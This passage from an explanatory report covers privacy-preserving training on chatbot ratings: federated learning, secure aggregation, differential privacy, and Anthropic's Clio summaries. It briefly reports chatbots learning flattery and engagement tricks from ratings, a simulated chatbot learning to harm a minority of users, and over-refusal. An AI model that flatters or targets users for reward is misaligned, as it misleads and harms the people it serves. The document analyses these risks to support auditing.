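Under the GDPR's necessity test, a company has to consider whether a less intrusive method would serve its purpose as well. Less intrusive methods include federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices; secure aggregation, which hides what each device contributes; and differential privacy, which limits how much the result can reveal about any one person. Google and Apple already use such methods in keyboards and other phone features, but training a large chatbot this way is much harder.

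### Training on data that stays on the phone

Suppose Tom's chatbot ran entirely on his phone, and his ratings stayed there too. The developer could still train a reward model on them with federated learning:

1. The server sends the current reward model to a few thousand phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy briefly on the conversations and ratings stored there.
3. Each phone sends back the change in the model's parameters, called an update.
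4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and repeats the process with other phones.

If θ stands for the model's parameters and Δ_i for the update from phone i, a round with m phones gives

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_m) / m

Tom's thumbs-down would affect the model, but Nadia's email would never leave his phone. His update could still reveal something about the email. Training a language model on a text changes the parameters that represent the words in that text, so the update might show that Tom's phone held a message about chemotherapy.

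Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. In a simple version, every pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones have the updates 2, 5 and 1. The first and second phones agree on 40, the first and third on 17, and the second and third on 63. The phones then send 59, 28 and −79. Each number looks meaningless alone, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all three, leaving the true total of 8. A real update contains millions of numbers, and a real system also has to cope with phones that lose their connection halfway through.

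The total can also reveal private information, especially after thousands of rounds, because the finished model may have memorised a rare phrase from one phone. Differential privacy addresses this risk by adding random noise.

### What epsilon means

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised method M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

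P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

If ε is 0, no person's data has any effect on the result. If ε is 1, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Many systems use a slightly looser definition, which adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side.

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* describes an ε of 10 as reasonable for a machine learning model and an ε of 1 as strong. An ε of 10 allows one person's data to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about 22,000, which by itself rules out very little. But ε is a worst-case limit, so a model may leak much less than its ε allows.

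In differentially private federated learning, each phone shrinks its update if it exceeds a fixed limit, and the server adds noise in proportion to that limit. The limit also restricts how much any one rater can change the model, which offers some protection against the few malicious raters described earlier.

### Counting hearts privately

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot gets more hearts than the old one, without learning who left them. Each chatbot is used by a group of a million people, and each person's phone sends one report, "heart" or "no heart". The heart rate is 0.1% for the old chatbot and 0.128% for the new one, as in Meta's test of its most aggressive version (Han and colleagues).

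One method adds the noise on the phone. Each phone sends the correct report with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and the opposite report otherwise. A phone whose owner left a heart is then e times as likely to report "heart" as a phone whose owner did not, so ε is 1. If the developer had thought there was a 0.1% chance that Tom left a heart, a "heart" report from his phone would raise that to only 0.27%.

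The developer can correct for the noise on average. If a share s of people left hearts, the expected share of "heart" reports is

q = 0.269 + 0.462s

so the developer subtracts 0.269 from the share it receives and divides by 0.462. In this case it would expect about 269,404 "heart" reports from the old chatbot's users and 269,533 from the new one's. The difference is 129 reports, but chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 627.

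After the correction, the typical error in the difference between the two heart rates is 0.136 percentage points, compared with 0.005 without the noise. The real increase of 0.028 points would be clear in the original data but too small to detect in the private data. To match the original precision, the developer would need about 800 times as many people, or 800 million in each group.

Hearts are an unusually hard case because nearly every "heart" report is false. For a signal that half of all users give, the same noise would require less than five times as much data as collecting it without noise. Weakening the privacy protection to an ε of 5 would reduce the error for hearts to 0.013 points, but a "heart" report would then raise the estimated chance that Tom left a heart from 0.1% to about 13%.

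The other method is to collect truthful reports and add noise once, to the total. For an ε of 1, the noise typically changes each total by about 1.4 hearts. Chance already makes the difference between the groups vary by about 48 hearts, so the added noise barely matters. However, users have to trust whoever adds the noise, because that party sees the true total. Secure aggregation can reduce the need for trust. If each phone adds a little noise and the server sees only the sum, the result is nearly as accurate as when a trusted party adds the noise.

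This calculation assumes one report per person. If Tom sends 30 reports and each has an ε of 1, the combined ε can reach 30, which gives him almost no guaranteed privacy.

### What Google and Apple do

Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses small language models to suggest words and correct typing. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 of these models, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Each round of training used at least 6,500 phones, and training a model typically took hundreds or thousands of rounds.

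For the seven models that rank possible words as people type, ε ranged from 5.13 to 9.56. The strongest guarantee was for Russian, with an estimated 6.6 million phones, and the weakest was for European Portuguese, with about 830,000. In a small population, the same phones have to take part more often, which weakens the guarantee.

Differential privacy had little effect on accuracy. The private model for US English was 0.11% more accurate at predicting the next word than an earlier neural model trained without differential privacy, though people chose its suggestions 0.39% less often. Xu and colleagues also used secure aggregation for two models, but it made training notably slower.

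Google has since moved the training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt the training data and upload it. Only servers with special hardware can decrypt it. The hardware keeps the data in memory encrypted and proves which program is running. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log of the programs that may use the data. Google's staff see only the differentially private results.

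The new system reaches more people because phones have less work to do. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days. Many phones never got a task, and others were interrupted before they finished. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

Training an English model this way took three weeks instead of two months and left typing speed about the same. Daly and colleagues report that its privacy budget was a third as large. That budget grows roughly with the square of ε, so ε fell by less than half, from about 7.5 to 4.2 by the conversion in the 2023 paper. The largest model they have trained so far has 10 million parameters.

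Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it introduced in 2024, although the data now leaves the phone. Sealed servers largely solve the problem of who adds the noise, but users have to trust the company that makes the chips. The system described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) does not yet protect against leaks through clues such as how long a program runs or how large an encrypted file is.

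In that system, a language model with 4 billion parameters runs inside the sealed servers, where it reads transcripts from Google's Recorder app and sorts them by topic. Only noisy totals leave the servers. A chatbot developer could use the same design to count how often users complain that an answer is wrong or too long. But Cheu and colleagues apply the privacy guarantee to each upload rather than each person, so it is weaker for people who upload often.

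Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how the company learns what people request from Genmoji, a feature that draws new emojis from a description, while leaving the data on their devices. Apple checks whether a certain phrase has appeared on the phones of people who have opted in to share analytics, and the phones sometimes send back a random answer. Hundreds of people have to use a phrase before Apple can detect it.

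That doesn't work for whole emails, because hardly any two are the same. Apple therefore has a language model write thousands of imaginary emails and sends numerical summaries of them to some phones. Each phone compares the summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports which imaginary email is closest, with random noise added to the report. Apple learns which imaginary emails are most typical and can use them to test or train its models.

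In its 2026 announcement of new models, Apple says it doesn't use people's private data or interactions to train its foundation models. This is consistent with the email method only if an imaginary email that users' phones helped to select doesn't count as users' data. Apple can learn from these methods what people write about, but not whether they liked the result.

### Learning preferences without pooling them

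*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies federated learning to people's preferences. Each person's device stores pairs of answers, records which one the person preferred, and uses this data to train a selector, a small model that predicts the better of two answers. The server averages everyone's selectors. The developer then has the chatbot write pairs of answers to prompts the developer already has, uses the averaged selector to choose between them, and trains the chatbot on the choices with DPO.

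This method is called FedBis. A second, FedBiscuit, groups people with similar preferences, trains a selector for each group, and combines the selectors' votes. It should be harder for a chatbot to exploit the mistakes of several selectors than of one.

The researchers simulated the users with public data, including the choices of 53 paid labellers who had compared summaries. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the chatbot's summaries to human-written ones, and its answers to GPT-4's. For methods with several versions, the table shows the best result.

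| Method | Summaries, Gemma 2B | Summaries, Llama 2 7B | Answers, Gemma 2B | Answers, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 76.8% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Federated DPO on the chatbot itself | 49.0% | 77.0% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| FedBis | 86.7% | 91.9% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 83.8% | 91.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |

Training a shared selector worked better than training the chatbot directly on people's devices. For Gemma's summaries, the best selector was the smallest, with half a billion parameters, which suggests that the part of the system on people's phones needn't be large. But the main comparisons don't include a selector trained on everyone's data in one place, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy is lost through federated learning. Using several selectors didn't clearly help either, since FedBis, which uses only one, did better in three of the four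 columns of results.

The method is also not differentially private, because the server receives each person's selector with no noise added. In principle, a developer could add noise while training the selectors. Any chatbot that then learned from the shared selector would have the same privacy guarantee, as long as the rest of its training used no private data. But each round in these experiments involved only five or ten people. The same amount of noise that Google used would have affected the average about 1,300 times as much with five people as with 6,500.

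Google has also used small private models to help evaluate large ones. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes models with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained privately on what people typed. Developers use these models' scores to help decide how much each test example should count when they evaluate a keyboard model with billions of parameters.

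### Why chatbots are harder

The companies' published accounts don't describe ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI learning from ratings in this way.

Model size is one obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes in a common format, and in ordinary federated learning each phone would have to download it, train it and send back an update of the same size. Apple's largest model for devices has 20 billion parameters and uses at most 4 billion at a time, so phones can now run quite large models. But training a model takes much more memory than running it.

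Noise is another problem. The method limits the size of each update as a whole but adds noise to every parameter, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters would get about 58 times as much total noise as one with 2.4 million. To keep the same balance between noise and signal, a simple version of the method would need about 375,000 phones per round instead of 6,500. Developers can avoid much of this by training only a small set of extra parameters, as Wu and colleagues did with their selectors.

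The main difficulty is that the largest chatbots run on the company's servers. Tom has to send Nadia's email to the company to get a reply, so federated learning can't keep it on his phone. The company could still promise to delete the conversation and keep only a noisy count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Or it could run the chatbot on sealed servers, as Apple does for its larger models, and train there too. That might work for a reward model, but the largest model trained this way at Google is hundreds of times smaller than even a small chatbot.

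### Private ratings can still reward flattery

These methods protect raters' privacy, but they don't change which answers people reward. In the café example, 60% of users liked the agreeable answer and 55% liked the frank one. Suppose 10,000 people rate each answer, and their phones add the same noise as in the hearts example. The typical error in the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so a 5-point gap would still be detectable. A chatbot could easily learn the preference for flattery from these ratings, even though the same noise completely hides a rise in hearts.

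Differential privacy is meant to preserve patterns that many people share. A simulated chatbot learned to harm 2% of users, which would be 20,000 people in a population of a million. The noise that hides what each of them did may not prevent a model from learning how to target the group. With 10,000 users, the group would have 200 members, and the noise might well prevent this. But it would also make it harder to learn from 200 people with an unusual, legitimate need.

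Private collection also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. Meta's researchers could trace the chatbot's extra goodbyes to users' heart reactions because they had the messages. Peng and colleagues could correct unfair complaints about refusals for the same reason. If the conversations had stayed on people's phones, a model on each phone could have tried to correct the labels, but nobody could have checked the corrections.

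Auditors can still test the finished chatbot with conversations they invent, but these tests can miss harm in situations nobody thought to include, as they did with the simulated booking chatbot. To know what to test, auditors need some idea of what happens in real conversations.

### Summaries instead of transcripts

Anthropic's Clio offers a partial solution. *Clio* (2024) presents it as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

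1. Claude reads each conversation and answers questions about it, leaving out personal details.
2. The system groups similar answers into clusters.
3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or users.
4. Claude writes a short description of each remaining cluster.
5. Claude checks the descriptions for details that could identify someone.

Clio needs the stored conversations, so the company still has to collect them, though fewer people read them. But Clio can make training on them less necessary. In an interview quoted by Willison, an Anthropic employee said the company used Clio to find subjects on which Claude refused too often. Anthropic then paid people to write new training examples on those subjects and generated others automatically, instead of training on users' conversations.

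Clio can also help find flattery. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) includes the example question of whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. An auditor could compare the answers across subjects, or before and after a change in training. Sharma and colleagues used Clio on 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. But privacy rules limited them to one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a user whose beliefs changed gradually over several weeks.

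Dropping small clusters can also hide rare harms from auditors. In the earlier example, a chatbot that harmed 2% of its therapy users would do so in about one conversation in 5,000. Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each, and a sample of that size would contain about 50 such cases. With a minimum cluster size of 100, Clio would drop these cases even if it grouped them all together. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but hide more rare harms.

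The summaries can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can lead to misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. The company withheld the answers to one question from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. Anthropic also warns that Claude's descriptions tend to overstate safety problems. Claude will find a fault in each conversation if the question asks what Claude did wrong.

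Flattery is especially hard to judge from a summary. An auditor who learns that Claude rarely pushes back on business plans still doesn't know how many of the plans were bad. Claude could judge the plans too, but a model that has learned to be too agreeable may also grade its own conversations too generously.

Clio's privacy protections also have limits. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they tested in their own copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries it was about to publish, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the attacker assumed in this audit was too weak.

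Differential privacy would provide a firmer guarantee, because it doesn't depend on a language model removing every name. *Urania* (2025) describes a Google system that adds it to summaries of this kind. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google researchers used the system to study image-generation conversations that they were not allowed to view. The guarantee covers only one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for someone who has had hundreds. Adding enough noise to protect all of a person's conversations would hide even more of the rare cases.

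The most practical way to check for flattery may be to use summaries to find subjects on which the chatbot rarely disagrees, then test it on those subjects with invented users whose plans and beliefs the auditor knows are bad. The developer could also ask some users, when they rate a conversation, for separate permission to read it. The people who agree won't be typical, and few will share their most private conversations, which may be where flattery does the most harm.
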